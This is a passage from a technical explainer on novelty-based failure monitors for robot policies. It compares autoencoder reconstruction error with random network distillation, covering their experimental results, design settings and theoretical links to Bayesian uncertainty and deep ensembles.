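At the midpoint, $x = 0$, this is zero, and so is the error, although the density there is about 2% of its value at either mode. The error peaks at about $5.0\,\sigma^4$ on both sides of the midpoint and falls to zero again at the modes. The 99th percentile of the nominal errors is about $5.4\,\sigma^4$, so a threshold set there would flag no point between the modes. It would flag $x = 6$, which is as far from the nearest mode as the midpoint is but has an error of $9\,\sigma^4$. Moving the modes further apart shrinks the unflagged region between them but never removes it, because the error at the midpoint stays at zero.

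Demonstrations that push a block from either side can produce two clusters of gripper positions, and a gripper stuck between them is in a state that few demonstrations cover.

Alain and Bengio saw the effect in a denoising autoencoder trained on 10,000 points generated along a spiral. The error was also low halfway between neighboring arms of the spiral, where there were no data. This contradicts earlier researchers' interpretation of reconstruction error as an *energy*, a quantity that is low where the density is high and high where the density is low. Their theorem assumes unlimited network capacity and small noise, and it gives little information about points like (100, 0), which training with small noise would never reach. Some of their networks behaved badly away from the spiral.

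The theorem does not cover a plain autoencoder with a bottleneck, but when Yoon and colleagues trained one on eight separate Gaussian clusters, its error was also low in the gaps between them. The theorem is also relevant to diffusion policies, because their networks learn by removing Gaussian noise and some monitors use their loss as a novelty score.

### Networks that copy unfamiliar inputs

Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes argue that such a network can become linear outside the data, where no further units switch on or off and the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, as in PCA. They trained small ReLU autoencoders on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and on points along a curve. In both cases, the autoencoders reconstructed some regions well outside the data almost perfectly.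 For the Gaussian, the error in that region was lower than in much of the area where the data lay. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did better on a single cluster, but with two clusters, a strip of low error appeared between them.

They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Decoding a pair of numbers far from the training codes gave an image that shared some features with the digits but looked like none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s gave a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error among nominal images was 1.61.

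Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so their experiment shows that blind spots exist but doesn't measure how often a camera would encounter one. Not every network had blind spots; they depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes a blind spot disappeared in one pass through the training data and returned in the next. One region of low error was useful because it contained an unusual diagonal 1 that a user would want to accept. Someone with only nominal data can't tell whether their network has blind spots. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well before relying on it, using optimization if the bottleneck is too large to search by eye.

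Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tested whether the missing digit had higher reconstruction error than the others. They also trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and tested on unrelated images. They evaluated each network by AUROC, where a value below 0.5 means unfamiliar images tended to have lower errors than familiar ones.

| Nominal images | Unfamiliar images | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
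|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits | The digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| Nine MNIST digits | The digit 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| Nine MNIST digits | Average over all ten choices | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Uniform gray images | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The plain autoencoder detected random noise every time, so it was not copying every input. It failed on images made of parts found in its training images. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the other nine digits contain enough strokes to build the one left out of training, and that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. A uniform gray image is even easier to copy, and its error was lower than a real photograph's more than 99% of the time. Something covering a robot's camera might go undetected for the same reason. The error of a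 variational autoencoder also failed on the gray images, with an AUROC of 0.002.

The last column of the table is Yoon and colleagues' repair. Their *normalized autoencoder* turns the reconstruction error into a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega} \exp\!\left(-\frac{s(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Because the total is fixed, making the nominal data more probable has to make other inputs less probable. In practice, each training step lowers the error on nominal images, generates other images that the network currently copies well, and raises the error on those. This supplies the pressure that ordinary training lacks. The price is that the software must generate the images by a random search at every step, and Yoon and colleagues tested detection only on small benchmark images.

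Making the bottleneck smaller is a simpler idea, but Bouman and Heskes' networks still missed some anomalies with only two numbers in the middle. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* that making it larger can worsen detection. They trained autoencoders on brain scans of healthy people and pasted a disc of altered brightness into test scans. The networks with larger bottlenecks copied healthy tissue better, but they also copied the disc. Overall, the models with the lowest reconstruction error tended to be the worst at locating the disc.

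### Texture, background and small hazards

A familiar input may also have a large error. Fine texture and sharp edges, for example, are hard to reconstruct even when they are common in the training data. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) point out in *ARES* that an autoencoder reconstructs some normal inputs better than others, while the usual score treats an error of a given size the same everywhere. They instead compare each input's error with the errors typical of its part of the code space.

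Meissen and colleagues simulated an autoencoder that removed the disc completely and whose only error was to blur the rest of the scan slightly. This blur made the disc hard to find when its brightness was between 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the range that covers most healthy tissue. For example, if the disc differs from the healthy pixels by 0.05, an edge elsewhere that the copy gets wrong by 0.1 produces a larger error and stands out more. Texture made almost no difference, and a disc with its pixels shuffled was no easier to detect than one painted a uniform average gray. Meissen and colleagues concluded that the method mainly finds unusually bright or dark spots, though they thought the problem might be less severe in color images.

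Robot monitors usually average the reconstruction error over the whole image, which makes small hazards harder to detect. Suppose a puddle covers 2% of a camera image and differs from the dry floor by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the autoencoder reconstructs dry floor in place of the whole puddle, the puddle adds only 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 to the mean squared error. If ordinary corridor images have errors of around 0.0025, and a poster or patterned carpet raises some of them by 50%, the puddle adds less than this ordinary variation. A lighting change of 0.2 across the whole image could add as much as 0.04, fifty times as much as the puddle, though the robot could probably keep driving.

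*An Encoder-Decoder Based Approach for Anomaly Detection with Application in Additive Manufacturing* (2019) describes the same dilution in images of 3D printing and computes the error in small windows instead. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2021) tests autoencoders for mobile robots at several image scales.

Squared error also does not reflect which details matter to the task. *ILeSiA* (2024) describes a robot that learned to pick up a peg while an autoencoder compressed its camera images. With a bottleneck of 12 numbers, the reconstructions often blurred the rotation of the peg, which covers few pixels. Bottlenecks of 48 or 64 numbers captured more angles but not all of them. In one frame the reconstruction left out the peg, and the system raised a false alarm. The paper suggests fixing this by retraining the autoencoder on new images after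 every run.

Changing what the autoencoder reconstructs can help more than changing its size. In Wellhausen and colleagues' terrain tests, an autoencoder on color images alone had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than chance, partly because concrete walls look like asphalt roads. With depth and surface normals added, the same design reached 0.945, almost level with the best normalizing flow. Chen and colleagues' saliency maps also change the input. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a pretrained video network to turn the footage into a feature vector, optionally joined with sensor data, which the autoencoder then reconstructs. Clouds and carpet patterns matter less if the features leave them out. But the autoencoder may still reconstruct an unfamiliar feature vector well, and it cannot detect a hazard that the video network has discarded.

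### Showing the detector a few anomalies

In *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on anomalies as well as nominal data. They drove a small wheeled robot through the corridors of office and university buildings and recorded 132,838 images. Of these, 27,716 showed one of 16 kinds of anomaly, including puddles, screws on the floor, open doors, passers-by and a badly focused camera. They staged most of the anomalies themselves, which put the robot at little risk.

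Their plain autoencoder compressed each image to 128 numbers, and its squared error had an AUROC of 0.67. Ignoring the reconstruction and training a normalizing flow on the codes of normal images raised the AUROC to 0.73. This fits the PCA example, where the code contained information that was missing from the error.

*Outlier exposure* adds known anomalies to the flow's training. If $\ell(x)$ is the flow's novelty score for an image $x$, the extra loss for a normal image $x_n$ and an anomalous image $x_a$ is

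$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma + \ell(x_n) - \ell(x_a)\bigr)$$

with $\gamma = 100$. The loss is zero once the anomaly scores at least 100 higher than the normal image, and otherwise training pushes the two scores apart. With all the anomalous training images, 18,201 of them, the AUROC reached 0.80. An ordinary classifier trained on the same normal and anomalous images reached 0.73. Just 64 anomalous images were enough to bring the flow to 0.75, and the gains leveled off after about a thousand. With fewer than 64, the classifier did worse than a flow that had never seen an anomaly.

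Most of the improvement from outlier exposure was on the kinds of anomaly included in training. Detection of other kinds improved slightly, and only when the training set included more than six types. Outlier exposure therefore helps a detector find hazards that someone has already thought of, but helps much less with unexpected ones. It also leaves the encoder unchanged. The autoencoder received the 512-pixel-wide images at a width of 64 pixels, so a screw on the floor may be lost before scoring. The labels mark whether something was unusual, not whether it would have stopped the robot, and the anomalies included harmless ones such as hanging cellophane.

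### Checking whether the meaning survives the copy

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, kept the autoencoder but changed how its output is compared with its input. They first repeated a test by Richter and Roy, in which an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits easily flagged letters as novel. When they instead removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training data and tested on those, the plain autoencoder missed 83% of them, because an unfamiliar digit is still made of familiar strokes.

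They first tied the size of the bottleneck to the number of known classes, $n$. It should have between $\log_2 n$ (rounded up) and $n$ units, or three to seven for seven digits. They chose seven, with wider layers of 512 and 128 units on either side, and the share of missed digits fell to 8%. They found those layer sizes by trying several, so the 8% may overstate how well the rule works.

The other change replaced pixel error altogether. They ran a digit classifier $c$ on both the original image and its copy and flagged the image as novel if the two answers differed:

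$$\text{novel if } c(x) \neq c(\hat{x})$$

A smudge in the background now counts only if it changes the answer, while a small change that turns one digit into another does count. This version missed none of the unknown digits or letters, and it flagged 20% of the known digits, up from 8%. Rausch and colleagues regard false alarms as the less serious error. But if a robot arm's monitor checked ten images per attempt with that false alarm rate, and the errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 89% of successful attempts.

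Rausch and colleagues were interested in driving but tested only on digits and letters. A robot policy has no classes to compare, so the nearest equivalent would be to run the policy on both the original observation and its reconstruction and compare the actions. This is harder for diffusion and flow-matching policies because their actions vary from run to run. The monitor would need several action samples for both the observation and the reconstruction to distinguish a bad reconstruction from ordinary randomness.

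## Random network distillation step by step

An autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, so texture and background affect its score even when they are irrelevant to the task. Random network distillation (RND) instead trains a network to match the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and never change. *Distillation* means training one network to imitate another, and the imitated network is normally large and capable. In RND, the imitated network computes an arbitrary but fixed function of the input. After training, the first network usually predicts these outputs well for inputs similar to its training data and badly for others.

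For a robot monitor the procedure has four steps:

1. Build a *target network* $f$ that turns an input $x$ into $k$ numbers. Give it random weights and freeze them.
2. Build a *predictor network* $\hat f_\theta$ that takes the same input and also returns $k$ numbers. Give it different random weights $\theta$.
3. Train only the predictor, on the nominal inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, to minimize
$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat f_\theta(x_i) - f(x_i) \rVert^2$$
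4. For a new input $x$, run both networks and take the remaining gap, the distillation error, as the novelty score:
$$s(x) = \lVert \hat f_\theta(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Two small linear networks show why training closes the gap between predictor and target on familiar inputs but can leave it open on unfamiliar ones. Let the target be $2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ and let the predictor start as $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$. In the nominal data $x_1$ varies, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so training moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the other two where they started. The remaining gap is $1.5x_2 - 1.5x_3$, and the score is its square. The familiar point (3, 0, 0) scores 0 and the unfamiliar point (3, 1, 0) scores 2.25. The score therefore depends on the predictor's random starting weights for the inputs that are always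 0 in the nominal data.

### A bonus for exploring video games

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* as an aid to exploration in reinforcement learning, not as an alarm. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Random trial and error rarely works when rewards are far apart, and in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge they can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A common remedy is to add a bonus $i_t$ for reaching unfamiliar states to the game's reward $e_t$, so that the agent learns from $r_t = e_t + i_t$.

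In a game with few possible states, the software can count the visits $n(s)$ to each state and give the agent a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. Counting fails for images because most exact images occur at most once. Burda and colleagues instead used the distillation error as the bonus and kept training the predictor on everything the agent encountered, so the bonus fades for states the agent visits often.

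*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tests the idea on MNIST digits. The predictor trains on a mix of images of 0 and images of one other digit. The share of the other digit varies while the total number of images stays the same, so the zeros stand for states the agent has seen many times and the other digit for rare ones. The distillation error on new images of that digit falls steadily as the number of its training examples rises, so the score reflects how many similar images the predictor trained on, not only whether it trained on any.

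This test was easier than the one on which Yoon and colleagues' autoencoders did poorly. Those autoencoders had trained on nine digits, whose strokes can form the tenth, while Burda and colleagues' predictor had trained almost entirely on zeros.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that received only the bonus, and not the game's own rewards, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent that received both averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The gains varied across games, and on Pitfall! the algorithm found no positive reward with or without the bonus.

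The bonus rose sharply when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably reach, it often stayed close to danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggested that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to stay in. The higher bonus near danger is encouraging for a failure alarm, but the bonus also rose when the agent picked up an object, which is often what a robot is supposed to do.

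### Where prediction error comes from

Any network that predicts something can be wrong for several reasons, and only one of them signals novelty. Burda and colleagues separate four:

- **Too little data.** The predictor has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, the part that a novelty score should measure.
- **Randomness in the target.** The same input can have different correct answers, so some error remains however much data there is.
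- **A model class too weak for the task.** The network is too small, or its input lacks information that the answer depends on.
- **Poor optimization.** A good predictor exists within the model class, but training does not find it.

Earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next observation, and their main problem was randomness. In a thought experiment known as the *noisy TV*, such an agent finds a television showing static and stays in front of it, because nobody can predict the next frame. Burda and colleagues saw the same problem when they changed their predictor's task to forecasting the next observation. In their version of the games, an action sometimes repeats at random. The agent moved back and forth between two rooms because, at the boundary, it could not predict which room it would be in after the next step. Its average score was 400.

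The target network in RND always gives the same output for the same input, which removes the second source of prediction error. The designer can also choose a target that the predictor is able to represent, which removes the third. An autoencoder's target is also fixed for a given input, since it is the input itself, but the bottleneck may prevent a perfect copy even of familiar inputs. When Burda and colleagues replaced the RND bonus with reconstruction error and kept everything else the same, the agent did worse than with RND but better than with no bonus.

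Poor optimization can still raise the novelty score, because a predictor that has not finished training has large errors on nominal data too. Noisy inputs can also raise it, even though the target is fixed. If a robot's camera faces a flickering screen, every image is new, and the score stays low only if the predictor generalizes to flicker it has not seen.

### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

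If the predictor's model class contains the target, training could produce a perfect copy of the target, whose error would be zero on every input. Burda and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In the linear example, training recovers all three weights if the three inputs vary independently in the nominal data, and (300, −50, 8) then scores 0 even if no training value exceeded 5.

In the MNIST experiment, the predictor could in principle have learned to match the target everywhere, but ordinary gradient descent did not reach that solution, and the error on rare digits stayed high. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) reported the same from their own experiments in *Random Expert Distillation*.

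The reply is convincing for the networks they tried, but it may not hold for a different network on different data. A milder form of the problem is well documented. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, found that the bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. They also found that RND detects large changes in a game's state but barely detects small ones, which they attributed to the features a random target provides. They therefore trained the target as well, so that similar states get clearly different outputs and the predictor's task stays hard. A robot's monitor may also have to detect small changes, such as a screw on the floor.

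### Design choices and the score

The basic procedure leaves many settings open, and most of the evidence about them comes from games. That evidence only partly applies to robots, because in a game the predictor trains continuously on new experience, while a robot monitor usually trains once on a fixed set of successful runs.

**Network size.** Burda and colleagues gave both networks the same convolutional encoder architecture, followed by dense layers. A predictor much smaller than the target would be unable to match it closely, so familiar but complicated inputs would score high. A very simple target would make unfamiliar inputs score low, because a predictor that can learn the target from a few examples can also easily match it on unfamiliar inputs.

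How the networks combine their inputs can matter as much as their size. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) uses the distillation error as a penalty to keep an agent's actions close to those in a fixed dataset. With most of the target designs it tested, including simple concatenation of state and action, the agent could not reduce the penalty to the level of the dataset's own actions. One design that worked was FiLM, which uses one input to scale and shift the features computed from the other. The other designs made the score hard for the agent to minimize, but the score may still have separated familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. An alarm uses the score without minimizing it, so it would not have this problem.

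**Output width.** With a single output, an unfamiliar input can score zero by coincidence. In the linear example, (3, 1, 1) is unfamiliar, but the two leftover errors of 1.5 and −1.5 cancel. Suppose both networks have a second output, where the target computes $x_2 + 2x_3$ and the predictor's weights on these inputs have stayed at zero. The second gap is then −3, and the score is 9. Wang and colleagues make the general argument. For each random function there are inputs outside the training data on which the trained copy happens to agree with it, but many different random functions rarely agree on the same input. They therefore average the squared error over $K$ outputs:

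$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat f_k(x) - f_k(x)\bigr)^2$$

They note that this lacks the theoretical guarantees of the older statistical method they started from. A typical width in recent work is 256. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses this width and also halves the squared distance, where others sum or average it. Because of such differences, the raw scores of two RND implementations are not comparable, and a threshold from one is meaningless in the other.

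**Input normalization.** The target network is frozen, so it cannot adjust its weights to the scale of its inputs. If that scale is unsuitable, the target's outputs may hardly vary and carry little information about the input. Burda and colleagues subtract the mean from each input dimension, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to the range from −5 to 5. Both networks receive the same normalized input.

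*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a study of eight exploration bonuses, tested how much the choice of input normalization matters. When the pixel values were only divided by 255, so that they lay between 0 and 1, the RND agent earned no reward in Super Mario Bros.

Normalization also affects how much each deviation contributes to a monitor's score. If a number in the observation embedding has a standard deviation of 0.001 across the demonstrations, a change of 0.005 reaches the clipping limit of 5 standard deviations, whether or not it affects the robot's movements. Clipping keeps such a number from dominating the score, but it also gives deviations of 5 and 50 standard deviations the same normalized value.

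**Initialization.** Pecháč and colleagues list the need for a well-initialized target as one of RND's main drawbacks. Before any training, the gap between the outputs of the two random networks is already larger for some inputs than for others. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) addresses this unevenness by replacing the single target with a random distribution of targets. In a monitor, an unfamiliar input that starts with a small gap may keep it after training and get a low novelty score.

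The overall scale matters less. If larger weights multiply every error by four, the threshold taken from successful rollouts grows by the same factor, so the alarms do not change. But a target with very small weights returns nearly the same output for every input, so the predictor can match it on almost any input.

Yuan and colleagues also compared two ways of drawing the random weights. Orthogonal initialization, which makes the weight vectors within a layer perpendicular to each other, worked better for RND in Super Mario Bros and worse in a maze game with locked doors. Of the eight methods, RND was the most sensitive to this choice.

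**Training length.** In games, the usual problem is that the predictor learns too fast. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) multiplied the predictor's loss by 0.01 to slow its learning, because the bonus often collapsed quickly. When Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of a game at once, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the experience so that it would learn no faster than with 32 copies. Yuan and colleagues tried updating the bonus networks at 100%, 50%, 10% and 1% of the opportunities and found no setting that was best across methods and games.

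A robot monitor should have low error on its nominal data, so it helps if the predictor learns that data quickly. But the error can also shrink on inputs outside the data. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* describes a related effect, in which the bonuses no longer match how often states occur in the data after many predictor updates. Successful rollouts kept out of training can show when the error on familiar inputs has stopped falling, but not whether the error on an unfamiliar input, such as a dropped object, has fallen too.

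### A specification from 2026

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) publish nearly every setting of an RND module for a vision-language-action model. They use reinforcement learning in simulation to fine-tune SmolVLA, a policy with 450 million weights that generates its movements by flow matching in ten steps.

The input to their module is a vector of 720 numbers, not camera images. The policy's action network computes these numbers in the last of the ten steps, and they are averaged over the 50 actions of the chunk. The vector reflects both what the robot observes and the movement the policy is about to make. The target and predictor each have 720 inputs, one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and 128 outputs. Each has about 217,000 weights, so together they are about a thousandth the size of the policy.

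Each input dimension goes through the same normalization and clipping that Burda and colleagues used, with running averages for the mean and variance. The score is the mean squared difference over the 128 outputs. After each round of data collection, the predictor takes four training steps on all the vectors from that round, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001.

The software then standardizes the score against recent scores and marks a state as novel if the result exceeds 1.28. If the scores were normally distributed, this would mark the highest tenth, but distillation errors may not be, so the real share may differ. The software caps scores at five standard deviations above the mean before adding them to the running statistics. Otherwise, a burst of novel states would raise the score that later states need to be marked as novel.

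The software uses the mark, together with an estimate of how well the policy is doing, to set how much random noise it adds to the robot's actions for exploration, rather than to raise an alarm. The noise level is 0.12 in familiar states where the policy does well and 0.42 in novel states where it does poorly. In three training runs with this controller, none of the seven tasks fell below half its initial success rate, by the study's main measure. With constant noise, at least one task did so in two of three runs. The experiment varied the whole controller, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from RND. The policy did not improve on its initial performance.

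A failure monitor could reuse the same networks but would need a different training schedule. The predictor here keeps learning from everything the robot does, including its failures, so the score for a repeated mistake falls as the mistake becomes familiar. This suits exploration, but a failure monitor's predictor has to be trained only on successes and then frozen.

### Random expert distillation

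RND was first used in imitation learning as a reward. Wang and colleagues, at Imperial College London, wanted a policy that could practice as well as copy demonstrations, so that it could learn what happens after its own mistakes. Practice requires a reward, which demonstrations don't contain, so they used RND to provide one. Later, RND-DAgger used it to decide when to hand control to a person in unfamiliar states, and Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues used it to predict failures.

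Their method, random expert distillation (RED), trains the predictor on pairs of states $s$ and actions $a$ from the expert's demonstrations. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$r(s,a) = \exp\bigl(-\sigma_1 \lVert \hat f_\theta(s,a) - f(s,a) \rVert^2\bigr)$$

where $\sigma_1$ is a constant that makes the reward close to 1 for most of the expert's own pairs. With $\sigma_1 = 10$, a distillation error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.90 and an error of 0.5 gives 0.007. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible, which means staying close to what the expert did.

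The reward never changes during practice. The main alternative, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's and rewards the policy for behavior that this network classifies as the expert's, so the reward changes throughout practice. Wang and colleagues also tested a reward based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They gave the autoencoder excess capacity instead of a bottleneck and penalized large weights to keep it from copying every input.

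They compared the methods on five simulated walking and reaching tasks, each with four demonstrations, and on a driving task with one human demonstration. The table gives the average reward for the walking and reaching tasks and the distance covered without a collision for the driving task. Higher is better for both.

| Task | RED | Autoencoder | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 | 3,478 | 3,614 |
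| HalfCheetah | 3,072 | 3,381 | 4,516 |
| Reacher | −10.4 | −10.9 | −32.4 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 | 4,098 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 3,553 | 3,779 | 3,187 |
| Driving | 4,825 | 4,378 | 795 |

RED and the autoencoder performed similarly, with RED ahead on four of six tasks. On the driving task, the standard deviations across five runs were above 1,500, so the gap between the two methods is weak evidence that either is better there. Both did far better than plain behavior cloning, which covered a distance of 1,033 on a track of 7,485. RED was also steadier than GAIL, with a standard deviation of 21 on Walker2d compared with 2,848 for GAIL.

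The driving task is the closest of the six to failure detection. The car had to avoid obstacles on a straight track, using 24 numbers that described its surroundings, position and speed. Both novelty-based rewards fell to about zero at collisions and near-collisions, although the one demonstration contained neither. For this task, the researchers also added a penalty for ending an attempt in a state far from the expert's behavior. The test favored the method because the expert never came near an obstacle, so every near-collision was unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would help little if an expert's demonstrations varied so much that they covered nearly every state and action, since the reward would then be about the same everywhere.

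On two of the walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, RED worked well only when the policy started from behavior cloning, while GAIL could start from a random policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages more exploration. RED's reward is also nearly flat far from the demonstrations, so it gives a random policy little guidance toward them. Training on a physical robot would also take a long time. The walking and reaching tasks allowed up to five million steps, which is about 69 hours of continuous movement at 20 actions per second.

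## What distillation error measures

Wang and colleagues used distillation error as a reward, treating it as an estimate of where the expert's data lie. The quality of that estimate depends on the two networks and on how long the predictor trains. With linear networks, both effects can be worked out by hand.

### Linear networks

In the principal-component example, the nominal data have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. A linear autoencoder gives the distant point (100, 0) a score of 0 and the much closer point (0, 0.3) a score of 0.09. Now let the RND target and predictor be linear networks with one output each, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the differences between their weights. The distillation error is

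$$s(x) = (m_1 x_1 + m_2 x_2)^2$$

Gradient descent on half the mean squared error multiplies the mismatch along each axis $j$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_j$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the data along that axis. With a step size of 0.1, the mismatch shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step along the first axis and 0.999 along the second. If both mismatches start at 1, they are $0.9^n$ and $0.999^n$ after $n$ steps.

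| Training steps | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Score of (100, 0) | Score of (0, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.90 | 0.000007 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | practically 0 | 0.0000000002 |

Before training, (100, 0) has a much higher score than (0, 0.3), but from step 56 onward its score is lower. The predictor learns the target quickly along the first axis, where the data vary a lot, and what it learns there holds as far out as 100. After 100 steps, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the nominal scores would be about 0.054, so the alarm would flag (0, 0.3) and miss (100, 0), as it did with the linear autoencoder.

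More training does not help. After 10,000 steps both scores are close to zero, but so are the nominal scores that set the threshold, so the alarm gives the same results.

Unlike principal component analysis, which keeps some directions and drops the rest, gradient descent eventually learns every direction in which the data vary, starting with those that have the most variation. The initial mismatch between predictor and target remains in full only in directions with no variation, however long training runs.

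### Reconstruction error in a larger space

A deep network can extrapolate nonlinearly. Wang and colleagues describe this case with a *kernel* $k(x, x')$, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Evaluating a kernel is equivalent to turning each input into a long, possibly infinite, list of features $\phi(x)$ and taking the inner product of the two lists.

Let $f$ be a random function that is linear in these features, and let $\hat f$ be the simplest function that agrees with it on all the nominal data. Then $\hat f$ is the projection of $f$ onto the space that the nominal feature lists span. If $P$ denotes that projection, and if the random functions point in all directions equally, the average squared error is

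$$\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[(f(x) - \hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \lVert \phi(x) - P\phi(x) \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the reconstruction error of principal component analysis computed on the features instead of the raw input, so the two novelty scores are the same under these conditions.

The kernel determines what the score can detect. With the ordinary inner product, the nominal data in the two-axis example span the whole plane, so the score is zero everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity fades with distance. Given enough examples, the score is then zero only on the *support* of the data, the region that the data can come from, so the point (100, 0) would score above zero.

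Wang and colleagues used this as motivation but did not claim that it holds for RND, because random neural networks are not guaranteed to point in all directions equally. They also assumed that the trained copy is the simplest one that fits, whereas RND's predictor starts from its own random weights.

### A guarantee against underestimation

Bayesian statistics represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing data by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over functions, and keeping the functions that agree with the data. The *posterior* variance at an input $x$ measures how much the remaining functions disagree there. In RND, the prior is the distribution from which the random target network is drawn.

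In 2020 Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, proved that uncertainty estimates of this type are conservative, meaning that they never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm. A short argument shows why such a bound is plausible. The predictor knows the target $f$ only through its values on the nominal inputs $X$. Under squared error, no guess at $f(x)$ can beat the average of all the functions that agree with those values, so

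$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(x) \mid f(X))\bigr]$$

for any predictor $\hat f$, however it was trained. Poor optimization can only add to the left side.

The inequality applies to the average over many random targets. The predictor can still match a single target by chance on an unfamiliar input, so one trained monitor may give that input too low a novelty score.

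Conservatism alone is easy to achieve, since a predictor that always returns zero satisfies the inequality even though its error does not depend on the training data. Ciosek and colleagues therefore also proved that the estimates converge to zero as the data grow. This matters for an alarm because overestimated uncertainty causes false alarms.

### Infinitely wide networks

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, replace the bound with exact formulas by studying networks whose hidden layers are infinitely wide. Their main tool is the *neural tangent kernel*. When a training step adjusts the weights to change the output at one input $x'$, the output at other inputs changes too. The kernel measures how strongly, as the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the weights $\theta$:

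$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A small training step on $x'$ does not change the output at $x$ if $\Theta(x, x')$ is zero, but it does if $\Theta(x, x')$ is large. For a linear network, the kernel is the inner product of the inputs.

In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and drifts as the network trains. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that both effects disappear in the infinite-width limit. The kernel is then a fixed function, and the outputs evolve according to a linear equation that can be solved exactly. For RND, let $\epsilon_0(x)$ be the gap between predictor and target before training. The gap after training is

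$$\epsilon(x) = \epsilon_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\epsilon_0(X)$$

where $X$ stands for all the nominal inputs, $\Theta_{xX}$ for the kernel values between $x$ and each of them, and $\Theta_{XX}$ for the table of values among them. On a nominal input the two terms cancel and the gap is zero. On an input that is unrelated to all of them, the second term vanishes and the original random gap remains.

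The solution also explains the link to deep ensembles. Suppose two infinitely wide networks train on the same nominal inputs with the same labels $Y$, one starting from the predictor's initial weights and the other from the target's. The identical label terms in their solutions cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, leaving the formula for $\epsilon(x)$. The distillation error on one output is therefore the disagreement between two ensemble members, whatever the labels $Y$ are, even though the target never trains.

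When Burda and colleagues introduced RND, they built on work by Ian Osband and colleagues to suggest that distillation error can be understood as uncertainty in predicting the constant zero function. In this interpretation, each output of the networks acts as one member of an ensemble.

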